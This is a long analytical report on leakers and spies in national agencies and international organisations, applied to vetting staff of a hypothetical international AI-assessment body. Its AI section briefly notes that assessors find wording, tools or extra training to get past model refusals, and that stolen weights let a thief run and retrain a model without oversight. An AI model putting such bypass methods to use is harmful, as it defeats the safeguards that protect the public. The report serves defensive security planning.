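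Rahman's motive is uncertain. His lawyers said he had a "misguided" belief that he could advance peace, and that a posting to Iraq had left him traumatised. According to The Intercept's *Trump Appointee Wanted to Lock Up CIA Leaker for a Decade* (2025), the judge gave weight to this and to his cooperation, and sentenced him to 37 months. She remarked that "something must have been going on" for someone so law-abiding to change so much. The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* argued that his guilty plea raised more questions than it answered.

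Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, seems to have acted out of resentment. He had feuded with a colleague and was furious at how managers handled it. In 2016 he copied the agency's hacking tools and sent them to WikiLeaks. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* calls this the largest data breach in the CIA's history. The agency discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks published the material about a year later, and it acknowledged in its own review that it might never have noticed if he had secretly given the tools to a foreign state.

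### Were the signs clear enough to act on?

In these cases, managers may have ignored some warning signs they should have acted on, but loyal staff show other signs so often that nobody could sensibly have acted on them.

Suppose that 5 per cent of loyal staff and 60 per cent of leakers are visibly angry or distressed at work at some point. At a base rate of 1 in 4,600, only about 1 in 380 of the people who showed this sign would be leakers. Now suppose that half of leakers and 1 in 1,000 loyal staff keep looking up secrets unrelated to their jobs after two warnings. About 1 in 10 of the people who did this would be leakers. The percentages are invented, but specific misconduct involving secrets is almost certainly rarer among loyal staff than unhappiness is.

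The first reading therefore fits Teixeira best. He was breaking the rules in front of his superiors, so they didn't need to predict anything. Their one excuse was that the wing encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings to understand the purpose of their work, which made his curiosity look less strange. But by January 2023 they had warned him twice. They could have restricted his access and checked what he had been reading, which would have done little harm to a loyal airman who was merely nosy. Continuous vetting would not have helped much, since it mostly checks records from outside the workplace.

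The second reading fits Snowden and, based on the public record, Rahman. Their colleagues are not known to have noticed anything that clearly pointed to a leak.

Manning's case falls between them. Her distress did not show that she would leak, and an army that removed every troubled soldier from intelligence work would lose many good analysts. But an outburst in which she had to be restrained was reason enough to suspend her access for a while, whether or not it made a leak more likely. Keeping writable disks out of the room would have been more reliable still, because the Army would not have needed to judge her character.

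### When a disclosure serves the public

Calling all of these people betrayers assumes the government was right to keep the information secret. Defenders of leaks argue that governments classify far too much, often to hide mistakes, and that the public can't correct abuses it doesn't know about. The best American evidence for this view is Snowden's disclosures, which revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of ordinary Americans in bulk. In May 2015 a federal appeals court found the programme illegal, and Congress then voted to end the government's collection. A secret court had approved the programme for years, so it might well have continued without the leak.

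Critics reply that a leaker puts personal judgement above rules he agreed to follow, and can seldom foresee the harm. Snowden took far more than evidence about the phone records. Herbig notes that his leak also alerted Chinese hackers who had broken into American defence programmes that the NSA was tracking them. After Sachtleben's leak, press reports suggested that a Western informer inside al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had to be pulled out quickly.

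Both arguments can be true of the same person. Snowden exposed an illegal programme and damaged intelligence work that most Americans would probably support. Manning released a video that the public had good reason to see, of an American helicopter crew killing Iraqi civilians and two Reuters journalists. But she also released hundreds of thousands of documents that she could not have read carefully.

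In 2006, a little over a year after Diaz mailed the detainees' names, the government released the same names after a freedom of information lawsuit. Prosecutors said that codes on his printout would also have revealed intelligence sources and methods. Diaz still thought the detainees' treatment was illegal, but he told the court that he had other ways to object and should have used them.

### The cost of penalising dissent

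American guidelines do not treat ordinary political disagreement as disloyalty. Other organisations also have practical reasons to be cautious about rejecting applicants who criticise their policies, even if they worry about hiring another Snowden.

Five of Herbig's seven leakers objected to a policy. If 30 per cent of loyal staff also object strongly to something their employer does, an objection multiplies the odds that someone is a leaker by about 2.4, raising the chance from 1 in 4,600 to about 1 in 1,900. An agency that rejected applicants with such objections would turn away nearly a third of the loyal ones. It would still miss people like Kim, Sachtleben and Teixeira, who seem to have wanted admiration more than a change of policy, and people like Diaz, whose objections arose years after hiring.

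Applicants would soon learn to hide their opinions too. Vetting depends on what people choose to disclose, so punishing them for being frank would make the rest of the process less informative. Applicants who refused to pretend would go elsewhere, including some of the people most willing to tell a manager that a programme is illegal or that a colleague is breaking the rules.

Serving staff also have a reason to keep a concern to themselves, or take it to a journalist, if they think that raising it internally will count against them at their next recheck. Manning complained repeatedly that she had nobody to talk to, at a time when the military could discharge her for being openly gay. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet partly because they expected security officers to overreact.

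An agency can instead assess security risk by how someone has handled secrets rather than by their opinions. It can also give staff an independent official to whom they may lawfully disclose classified evidence of wrongdoing. Such an official would probably not have stopped Teixeira, who had no wrongdoing to report, and might not have satisfied Snowden, since judges had secretly approved the phone records programme. This option is most likely to work for someone like Diaz, who had a specific legal complaint and knew of other ways to raise it.

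## Spies and leaks in international organisations

An international organisation employs people from many countries, some of them rivals, and usually has no police or intelligence service of its own. It therefore depends on its member states to vet people and catch spies. NATO, for example, shares its secrets with people whom their own governments have cleared. The public knows of only a few betrayals in such bodies, and usually knows little about how the people involved were vetted beforehand.

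### Rainer Rupp at NATO headquarters

Rupp grew up in West Germany, studied in Mainz and went to work for a British bank in Brussels. By then he was also working for East German intelligence, according to Jungle World's *Geheimdienstlich beraten* (1999). In 1977 he got a job in NATO's economics department, and The Independent reported that he began delivering secrets two years later.

At his trial in 1994, Rupp said he had taken documents home from headquarters, photographed them and passed them to the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The Stasi forwarded them to the KGB. Some bore NATO's highest classification, Cosmic Top Secret. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to 12 years in prison, and prosecutors called his case the worst espionage case in the alliance's history, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

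It is unclear how Rupp was vetted, though West Germany presumably cleared him before he saw such documents. In The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world*, he recalls that people knew he had been left-wing in his youth and assumed he would grow out of it. This is his own account, given in retirement and meant to amuse. If it is accurate, those people misjudged Rupp by making an assumption that would have been correct for most former student radicals.

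Rupp spied undetected until the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The police arrested him and his British wife in 1993 while they were visiting Germany. The Los Angeles Times article *Germany Arrests Top NATO Official, British Wife in Spy Case* reported that the clues came from Stasi files that had passed into Western hands. If East Germany had survived, he might have retired from NATO without being caught.

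### Herman Simm, who ran the clearances

Simm was a Soviet-era policeman who became head of the police in newly independent Estonia. He lost that job in 1995 for spending the agency's money too freely, according to The Ukrainian Week's *The Estonian Secret Services* (2013). He then took a minor post at the defence ministry but soon rose to lead the department that protected state secrets. After Estonia joined NATO in 2004, he had full access to many of the alliance's secrets as head of the National Security Authority, according to *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009). His duties included handling security clearances for military and intelligence staff, according to the Estonian-Canadian news site eesti.ca, which adds that Russia also wanted him to identify potential recruits.

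Simm had been working for Russia's foreign intelligence service since about 1995. Schmid and Ulrich (2010) describe in *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* how he went to the presidential palace in February 2006 to receive a medal for his service to the nation. He pleaded guilty to treason in 2009 and was sentenced to twelve and a half years. The Irish Times' *Estonian spy jailed for passing information to Russia* puts the number of pages he passed at more than 2,000, while Maclean's' *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians* puts it at nearly 3,000.

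Maclean's puts the payments to Simm at about $131,000, or roughly $10,000 a year. Extra income that small would be hard to see in bank records, so Simm was much harder to catch through financial checks than Ames.

Many experienced officials in the new member states had served the Soviet system, which complicated vetting. Leivat, writing for the same site, explains that NATO members agreed not to reject former Communist Party members automatically but to disqualify anyone who had attended one of the party's elite schools. Russian handlers then told their agents to hide such schooling. The rule could work only if vetters could check whether an official had attended one of these schools, and the best evidence was presumably in Moscow.

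Simm's dismissal from the police is the most obvious warning sign in his record. It suggested poor judgement with public money, though nobody has shown that it had anything to do with Russia. A cautious ministry could still have treated it as a reason not to put him in charge of secrets.

Simm was careful to meet his handlers outside Estonia. The Warsaw Institute reports that one of them led Western services to him, and that he lost his post as security chief in 2006 but kept copying documents as an adviser. The Estonian security police collected evidence with help from allies and arrested him in September 2008. Leivat credits efficient counter-intelligence, which is fair for the final investigation, but Simm had by then been spying for more than a decade.

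According to Spiegel's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy "Most Damaging in Alliance History"* (2010), a classified 141-page NATO damage report called Simm the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history. German prosecutors had said much the same of Rupp. Simm's position made him unusually dangerous. When a member state vouches for its own people, the other members have to trust the officials who do the vouching, and Russia was paying the most important of those officials in Estonia. Careful vetting by other national authorities would not have made up for this, because documents that NATO sent to Estonia went through his office.

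### The intern with two birthdays

In 2022 the International Criminal Court in The Hague accepted an intern who claimed to be Victor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian born in April 1989. The Dutch intelligence and security service, AIVD (2022), said he was an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. His real name was Sergey Cherkasov, and Bellingcat's *The Brazilian Candidate* (2022) gives his birth date as September 1985.

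The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, warned the International Criminal Court and the Dutch immigration service about an incoming intern it had identified as a Russian spy. The immigration service refused him entry in April and put him on the first flight back to Brazil. *Russian spy tried to penetrate war crimes court, say Dutch* reports that the internship would have given him access to the court's building and computer systems while it was investigating alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine.

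Intelligence services call such an officer an "illegal", meaning one who lives under a false identity with no visible link to his government. The AIVD said that illegals train for a very long time and are hard to find, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). The Dutch also published a four-page document from around 2010 in which Cherkasov set out his invented life story, including the address of a restaurant in Brasília that he said served the best brown stew in town.

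Most vetting is bad at detecting a false identity because it checks the past of the person the applicant claims to be. A police records search for Ferreira would find nothing, and a former professor who knew him only by that name could honestly recommend him. An investigator would have to go back further and find someone who remembered him as a child. The court could not do that in Brazil without help, and it would take a lot of effort to vet an intern this way.

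This is the only one of these cases in which someone stopped a spy before he got in. It is good evidence that a host country's intelligence service can protect an international body, but weaker evidence that such bodies can rely on that protection. The Dutch had their own reasons to look for Russian officers, and might have been less helpful if the intern had worked for an ally of the Netherlands.

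### The OPCW and Douma

In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning chemical weapons, sent a fact-finding mission to Syria to investigate a reported chemical attack that had killed dozens of people in Douma. The mission's final report, published on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. That May an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of academics who doubted the attack. It argued that someone had probably placed two gas cylinders by hand, whereas the official account was that they had fallen from the air.

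The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) gives the results of a seven-month inquiry in which outside investigators interviewed 29 people. It refers to two former employees only as Inspectors A and B, although by then many people inside and outside the OPCW knew they were Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan.

Henderson wrote the assessment. According to the inquiry, he contacted companies about an engineering study without permission, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He then recruited university professors and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. Investigators found files on the drive that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected, its top category. Henderson also showed drafts to at least seven colleagues who had no need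 to see them.

The inquiry found that Whelan, who had left in August 2018, kept approaching former colleagues to discuss Highly Protected information. It concluded that both men had committed deliberate and serious breaches, but it did not find enough evidence to say that either had sent the assessment to the website, and it never established who did. The OPCW said both men refused to cooperate, although Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) notes that Whelan had replied with questions about the inquiry's procedure and scope.

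Both inspectors say they were defending the science. Whelan (2026) writes that German toxicologists had told the OPCW that chlorine did not cause the deaths, and that the final report left this out. He wrote to the Director-General in March and April 2019 and asked for a meeting, but did not get one. In August he emailed two colleagues who had been with him in Germany. According to Whelan, an official told them that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person." The OPCW responds to his wider criticism that he left before the mission did most of its analysis and that he did not know what it had found. In a letter that the Ron Paul Institute quotes, Whelan replied that later evidence did not excuse leaving out earlier facts.

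Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process in censuring him and awarded him 20,000 euros; he had initially asked for 350,000. The ruling attracted little attention until April 2026, when he and his supporters presented it as a vindication. Al-Bab, a site run by a journalist who has written a book against those who deny the Syrian attacks, replies that the case was about disciplinary procedure and settled nothing about Douma.

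Al-Bab is right about the limits of the ruling, but if the procedure was unfair, outsiders also have less reason to rely on the OPCW inquiry's conclusions about Whelan. The finding against Henderson is stronger because forensic evidence from the USB drive supports it, although he didn't give the inquiry his account.

*'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), an article sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW's case against him included his two letters to the Director-General, because they contained classified details about the toxicologists. Maté presents this as an admission that the OPCW buried the evidence, but the passage he quotes says only that the final report did not include the information, without giving a reason. If Maté is right about the charge, it is an odd one, because the head of an organisation is presumably entitled to read its secrets. Staff who think that writing to the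 head is a breach may decide that they have little to lose by going to the press.

According to Al-Bab, Whelan presented his evidence in Brussels in October 2019 under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks published a series of internal documents over the following weeks. In January 2020, members of the UN Security Council heard Henderson's criticisms. A United Nations (2020) document from that meeting describes him as a member of the fact-finding mission, but the OPCW denies that he was one.

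Better vetting would probably not have prevented any of this. Henderson had worked at the OPCW for more than eight years and Whelan for more than thirteen before they left and the organisation hired them back. Both had been team leaders, and the OPCW knew their work far better than a background investigator could have. The dispute arose from an investigation that had not yet begun when it rehired them. The OPCW's remedies were more training, a yearly signed statement from staff about their duties, and a review of its rules, none of which concerned vetting.

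In April 2018 the Dutch caught four Russian intelligence officers in a car park next to the OPCW's headquarters, trying to break into its wireless network. Al-Bab points out that in April 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's assessment appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter about the cylinders that closely resembled it. This suggests someone may have passed the assessment to Russia, but engineers looking at the same photographs could also have made similar arguments.

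### Inspectors who served their own governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. Iraq kept moving evidence before the inspectors arrived, so in 1996 a special team, with American help, began listening to Iraqi communications.

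In January 1999 Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had seen what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM inspectors had helped the United States gather intelligence for use against the Iraqi government. American officials partly confirmed this within days. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that equipment inspectors had secretly installed picked up the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's closest guards, on and off, for nearly three years. The United States took over the operation in March 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, it gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

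American officials called the extra intelligence a by-product. They argued that the units hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about him. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that they denied the aim was to help overthrow him.

It is harder to explain a second operation as a by-product. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a Post report from March 1999, which said that American technicians had built a video link for UNSCOM's cameras and hidden antennas in it. The antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM had not authorised this and did not benefit from it. Gellman wrote that the CIA told the American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. Rolf Ekeus, who was chairman when the Americans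 installed the equipment, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians should have found the antennas. The White House would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

The evidence for this second operation is weaker than the evidence for the first because it comes mostly from unnamed officials. But former inspectors later gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Spies' Role Debated in U.N. Inspections of Iraq* (2002). They said that undercover American agents planted a device in Baghdad in 1998, hid the signals it intercepted in the UN's encrypted data and sent them to the NSA. According to Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, Ekeus complained in 2002 that the Americans had wanted to know where Saddam was, which was not the inspectors' business.

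National vetting does not protect an international organisation against this kind of betrayal, because a clearance is a judgement that someone will be faithful to the government that issued it. The Americans who planted the devices presumably held high clearances, and by Washington's standards they were loyal and discreet. When a government's interests conflict with the organisation's, an employee's loyalty to that government may make them a greater risk to the organisation.

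A UN panel on Iraq recommended in 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. This would help, because someone whose next promotion depends on a ministry at home has a reason to do what it asks. It would not remove the problem, since a UN employee may still want to help his country or fear for relatives there. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear weapons programmes, agreed that states should not use inspections for their own spying, but warned that inspectors would be much less effective if they stopped exchanging information with governments.

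Iraq may also have had sources in the UN. UN officials suspected that Iraqis assigned to the organisation were telling Baghdad where the inspectors were going, according to a January 1999 report that Global Policy Forum reproduced.

### Leaks that end in a staff tribunal

Most disclosures from international bodies are probably less dramatic. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1566* (2025) upheld the UN's decision to remove a senior investment officer at its staff pension fund, who had joined in 2007. His offences included giving confidential and commercially sensitive information to the media. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1567* (2025) concerned a former deputy director in the same office. The UN had dismissed her on several grounds, including trying to disclose sensitive information and influence member states.

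The charges against the two of them did not involve a foreign power. An organisation that focuses only on spies may overlook an employee who is in conflict with management and knows a reporter.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

| Case | Who received the information | When it began | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupp | East Germany, then the KGB | Already an agent when NATO hired him | Stasi files |
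| Simm | Russia | Around the time he joined the ministry | A Russian handler led Western services to him |
| Cherkasov | Nobody, as he never started | Already a GRU officer when he applied | Dutch intelligence |
| Henderson | Professors and colleagues | During the Douma investigation | His assessment appeared online |
| Whelan (censure overturned) | Former colleagues | After he left | The inquiry into Henderson's assessment |
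| UNSCOM | The United States | During the inspections | Officials talked to newspapers |

As far as is publicly known, routine vetting exposed none of these people, but the table, like the American files, leaves out anyone whom vetting kept away from secrets. The cases also show how much discovery depended on luck. If the Stasi had destroyed the files that exposed Rupp, he would be missing from the table without anyone knowing.

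We can't calculate a rate because we don't know how many betrayals there were or how many people had access to secrets over the same period. Organisations have good reasons to handle such cases quietly, since a scandal can make members less willing to share information, and accusing an employee may mean accusing a member state. NATO kept its damage report on Simm secret until journalists obtained it. These bodies also publish nothing like the annual American counts of clearance holders.

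It is also unclear what to count. Whelan's case could count as one betrayal or none, and the eavesdropping in Iraq could count as one operation or as the work of dozens of people, some of whom thought they were helping the UN.

Even perfect records would not help much with so few cases. Suppose a body knew that it had employed exactly two spies in 40 years. If spies turn up independently and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 0.2 to 7 spies per 40 years, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest. An estimate for NATO would also be of little use for estimating the rate at the International Atomic Energy Agency or a chemical weapons inspectorate, which hire different people and interest different spies.

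When the OPCW reviewed its confidentiality rules after Douma, it compared them with those of six other international organisations. If a similar group also pooled anonymous figures on how many staff had access to secrets, how many incidents occurred and how each came to light, it could learn more in ten years than outsiders have learned since Rupp's arrest.

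## How far vetting would protect hazardous AI evidence in an international body

An international body that assessed dangerous AI systems would have as much trouble vetting its staff as NATO or the OPCW, and some of its secrets would be much easier to steal in full. Suppose governments create such a body, with 120 assessors from many countries who judge whether new AI models could help people make weapons or break into computer networks. There seems to be no published study of how well vetting protects material like this, so any estimate has to combine the older evidence about spies with recent cases and rules from the AI industry.

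### What the assessors would know

A test result might show that a model can guide a biology student past the hardest step in making a dangerous virus, or that it can break into a certain type of network without help. The finding could fit on one page, and an assessor could remember it, as Robert Hoffman remembered how the Navy tracked submarines. A hostile reader would learn from it which model to use and for what.

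The assessors would also know how they got the model to show the capability. AI models usually refuse dangerous requests, so assessors look for wording, software tools or extra training that gets past the refusal. A working method may be only a few lines of text, and anyone with access to the same model could try it.

A few assessors might have access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer watching and train it to stop refusing requests. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours.

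Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. If a method leaks, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can block the method or withdraw the model. A test result matters less once better models are available to everyone. But nobody can recall stolen weights, and the thief can copy them, so a single disclosure may be total and irreversible.

Rechecking cleared staff protects secrets less when a thief can take everything at once. James Hall sold Army documents for seven years, so a recheck that exposed him in the second year would have protected most of them. Someone who copies a model's weights may do all the damage in one evening. Catching the thief a month later might deter others, but it would not get the weights back.

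### How institutes and developers restrict such material

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several leading models before their release. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and some of its jobs need no vetting. Lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting usually requires at least ten. AISI asked for Developed Vetting when it advertised a post testing models in biology and chemistry, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*. A virologist who had moved to London five years earlier would probably not have qualified.

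The residence rule makes sense because British vetters can check records and find an applicant's acquaintances most easily in Britain. An international body would struggle to copy it. Most of its assessors would have spent ten years in some country, but that country's government would hold the records, and it might be the government most interested in the evidence the assessors saw.

The American arrangements are harder to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published its framework for testing the most advanced models. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither they nor the government has to release the results or say who took part. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many officials see a dangerous result or what vetting they have had.

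AI developers have started to borrow methods from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, and says that it vets people strictly and limits their access. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. The companies have not said how many spies or thieves these measures have stopped.

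Such measures may also be recent. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. Former employees who complained and lost the argument may remember the worst examples. But their complaint was about access, which better vetting would not have fixed.

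### Insiders at AI companies

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented. He came to the United States in 2010, worked for several technology companies and joined Google in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began stealing from Google in 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says he uploaded files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. According to an indictment, he took more than 1,000 files, which described Google's chips and the software that links them into supercomputers for training AI.

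In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported that August in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand, but he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison.

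If the prosecution's dates are right, even an excellent check in 2019 would probably have found no plan to steal. A recheck in 2023 might have done better, because by then Ding had attended investor meetings in China and founded a company there. Prosecutors say he had told Google about neither this company nor the one that courted him. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports an allegation that he also got around a simple physical control by having an intern use his identity card several times while he was in China, so that he appeared to be in the office. He was still working at Google seven months after the last upload.

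In another case, which has not reached trial, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who was an engineering lead at OpenAI, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in September 2026. OpenAI found the device two days later. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage or acted for a foreign government, but later said they had found trade secret material on his computer. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors asked the judge in December to revoke his bail.

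The case against Alfozan is unproven, so we can't count it as a betrayal, but it illustrates how hard it is to interpret foreign ties. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report the government's claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting Alfozan for an AI project, and that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bond. A security officer might see divided loyalties in this, though a skilled engineer can expect job offers from home, and consulates often help citizens in trouble abroad. Many loyal employees of an international body would have similar ties.

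Neither case involves dangerous test results or model weights. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. It has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of, so the warning shows that such attempts happen but not that they are common.

### A worked example with 120 assessors

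Nobody has measured the accuracy of vetting as a whole, so the example below uses the generous accuracy that the National Research Council assumed for a polygraph in its 10,000-person illustration. At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 per cent of betrayers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of loyal people. At the strict setting, it catches 20 per cent and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent.

Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates would, at some point in the job, give evidence to someone not entitled to it. If each assessor has a chance p of being such a person, and one assessor's conduct is independent of another's, then:

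Chance of at least one betrayer among 120 = 1 − (1 − p)^120

Without vetting, p is 1 in 100 and the chance is 70 per cent. The earlier calculation for rare spies puts p at about 1 in 420 for people who pass the sensitive check and 1 in 124 for those who pass the strict check. The formula then gives a chance of 25 per cent with the sensitive check and 62 per cent with the strict one. The table also shows the results if 1 in 1,000 people would betray, and if half of the betrayers turn only after the check and so look like everyone else during it.

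| Chance of at least one betrayer among 120 | 1 in 100 would betray | 1 in 1,000 would betray |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 70% | 11% |
| Sensitive check | 25% | 3% |
| Strict check | 62% | 9% |
| Sensitive check, half turn later | 53% | 7% |
| Strict check, half turn later | 66% | 10% |

The sensitive check helps a good deal if the betrayers are already detectable when they are vetted, but in the 1 in 100 case it loses more than half of its benefit if half of them turn later. If all of them turned later, the chance of a betrayal would stay at 70 per cent however accurate the check was. The files of known American spies suggest that most decided to spy after their first vetting, so assuming that only half turn later may overstate the check's benefit.

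These inputs are illustrative, and both base rates are far above the known American ones. At the career rate of 1 in 45,000 for known spies with Top Secret clearances, the chance of at least one among 120 people would be about 0.3 per cent, and at the rate of 1 in 4,600 for serious leaks it would be 2.6 per cent. The true rate in an international body could be higher, because many betrayals are never discovered and several states might try to get people into such a small and valuable organisation, but nobody knows whether it would reach 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in 100.

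The figures also depend on the assumption that people betray independently. If people only ever betrayed in pairs, 120 assessors would make up 60 pairs, and a 1 in 100 chance for each pair would give a 45 per cent chance of at least one betrayal instead of 70 per cent. But any betrayal would then involve two people who could cover for each other. Staff turnover raises the risk. If 480 people held the 120 posts over twenty years, the 25 per cent in the table would become 68 per cent.

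### Why national evidence may not transfer

The American evidence comes from people vetted by the government whose secrets they would keep. An American engineer who is pressured by a foreign intelligence service can report it to the FBI, which is on her side. An assessor at an international body may be pressured by her own government, which might also employ her husband and decide on her next job. She can report it to the body's security office, but that office can't protect her family at home.

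Some assessors would disclose evidence without any pressure because they would put their own government first, as the Americans who hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment presumably did.

The usual warning signs would also be less informative. Foreign attachments were the most common concern among known American spies, but nearly everyone in a body that recruits from many countries has close relatives in a country that some other member distrusts.

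Records would also vary, since one country may have reliable files on police matters, debts and employment while another has few records or refuses to share them. A state that wants to place an agent can supply a perfect file, or an invented identity like Sergey Cherkasov's. Gaps in records can make innocent candidates from poorly documented countries look evasive. The National Research Council cites evidence of a similar problem with the polygraph, where truthful people from stigmatised groups may show the reactions examiners expect from liars.

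Legal immunity may weaken deterrence. UN officials have immunity for what they do in their official capacity, although the Secretary-General can waive it. Stealing a model would hardly count as an official act, but police might have to settle that question and get permission to enter the building before they could investigate. An assessor who passed evidence to his own government might not have broken any law at home. American research on spies covers people who faced long prison sentences if caught, so it doesn't show how people behave when they expect to resign quietly and get a government job.

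A base rate is less useful when states place agents deliberately. Suppose five states each nominate one agent, and the agents are no better than other people at passing the check. At the sensitive setting, each has a 1 in 5 chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. At the strict setting, it is over 99.9 per cent. Trained agents might do better, and a state whose candidate fails can nominate someone else.

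But an international body would have some advantages over a national agency. With only 120 posts, it could investigate each candidate more thoroughly than a government that vets millions. Many candidates would be scientists with long public careers, and co-authors in several countries could confirm their identities. Rival states would have reason to expose each other's agents, but also to smear each other's honest experts, so the body would need to see the evidence behind any warning, which intelligence services are often reluctant to show.

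### The cost of turning away experts

If 1 in 100 candidates would betray the body, it would have to screen about 144 people at the sensitive setting to fill 120 posts. It would turn away 24, about 23 of them loyal. If 1 in 1,000 would betray it, it would turn away 23, most likely all loyal. If the test were less accurate, with an index of 0.80, but still caught 80 per cent of betrayers, the body would have to screen about 189 people and turn away 69.

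Replacing 23 people would be hard, because an AI assessor may need to understand both virology and how large models are trained, and few people do. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), most American experts in AI security work outside government, and hiring and clearance take too long to bring them in during a crisis. If only four people could do a certain test well, the sensitive check would have an even chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them.

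The losses would probably fall unevenly, because some candidates have foreign ties or missing records that make them easy to suspect. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) describes the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. Because these were prosecutions, they don't give a false positive rate for vetting, but they show what can happen when officials treat ordinary scientific collaboration as a sign of disloyalty. The National Research Council also pointed out that skilled people may leave or never apply because they fear a false accusation.

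Wrongly excluding experts can be dangerous. If the body turns away the one virologist who would have recognised that a model's answer was correct, it may declare a dangerous model safe. It would also lose credibility with any country whose scientists it kept rejecting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American laboratories can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. That also seems right for an international body, which could not sensibly exclude foreigners. But the approach depends on measuring each person's risk, and research on spies gives only limited evidence that this is possible.

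### What a favourable decision could justify

The body could justify refusing an applicant if vetting revealed something specific, such as a false identity, an undisclosed paid role with an AI developer or past mishandling of secrets. These facts matter whether or not they predict espionage, and the body can ask the applicant to explain them. A suspicious polygraph chart or an unusual number of relatives abroad would justify a closer look but not a refusal.

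Vetting could not justify giving any one person unrestricted access to the evidence. On the figures above, a group of 120 people who had all passed the sensitive check would still have a 25 per cent chance of including a betrayer. If only ten people had full access, the chance would be about 10 per cent without vetting and about 2 per cent with it. In this example, limiting full access to ten people would reduce the risk more than vetting all 120.

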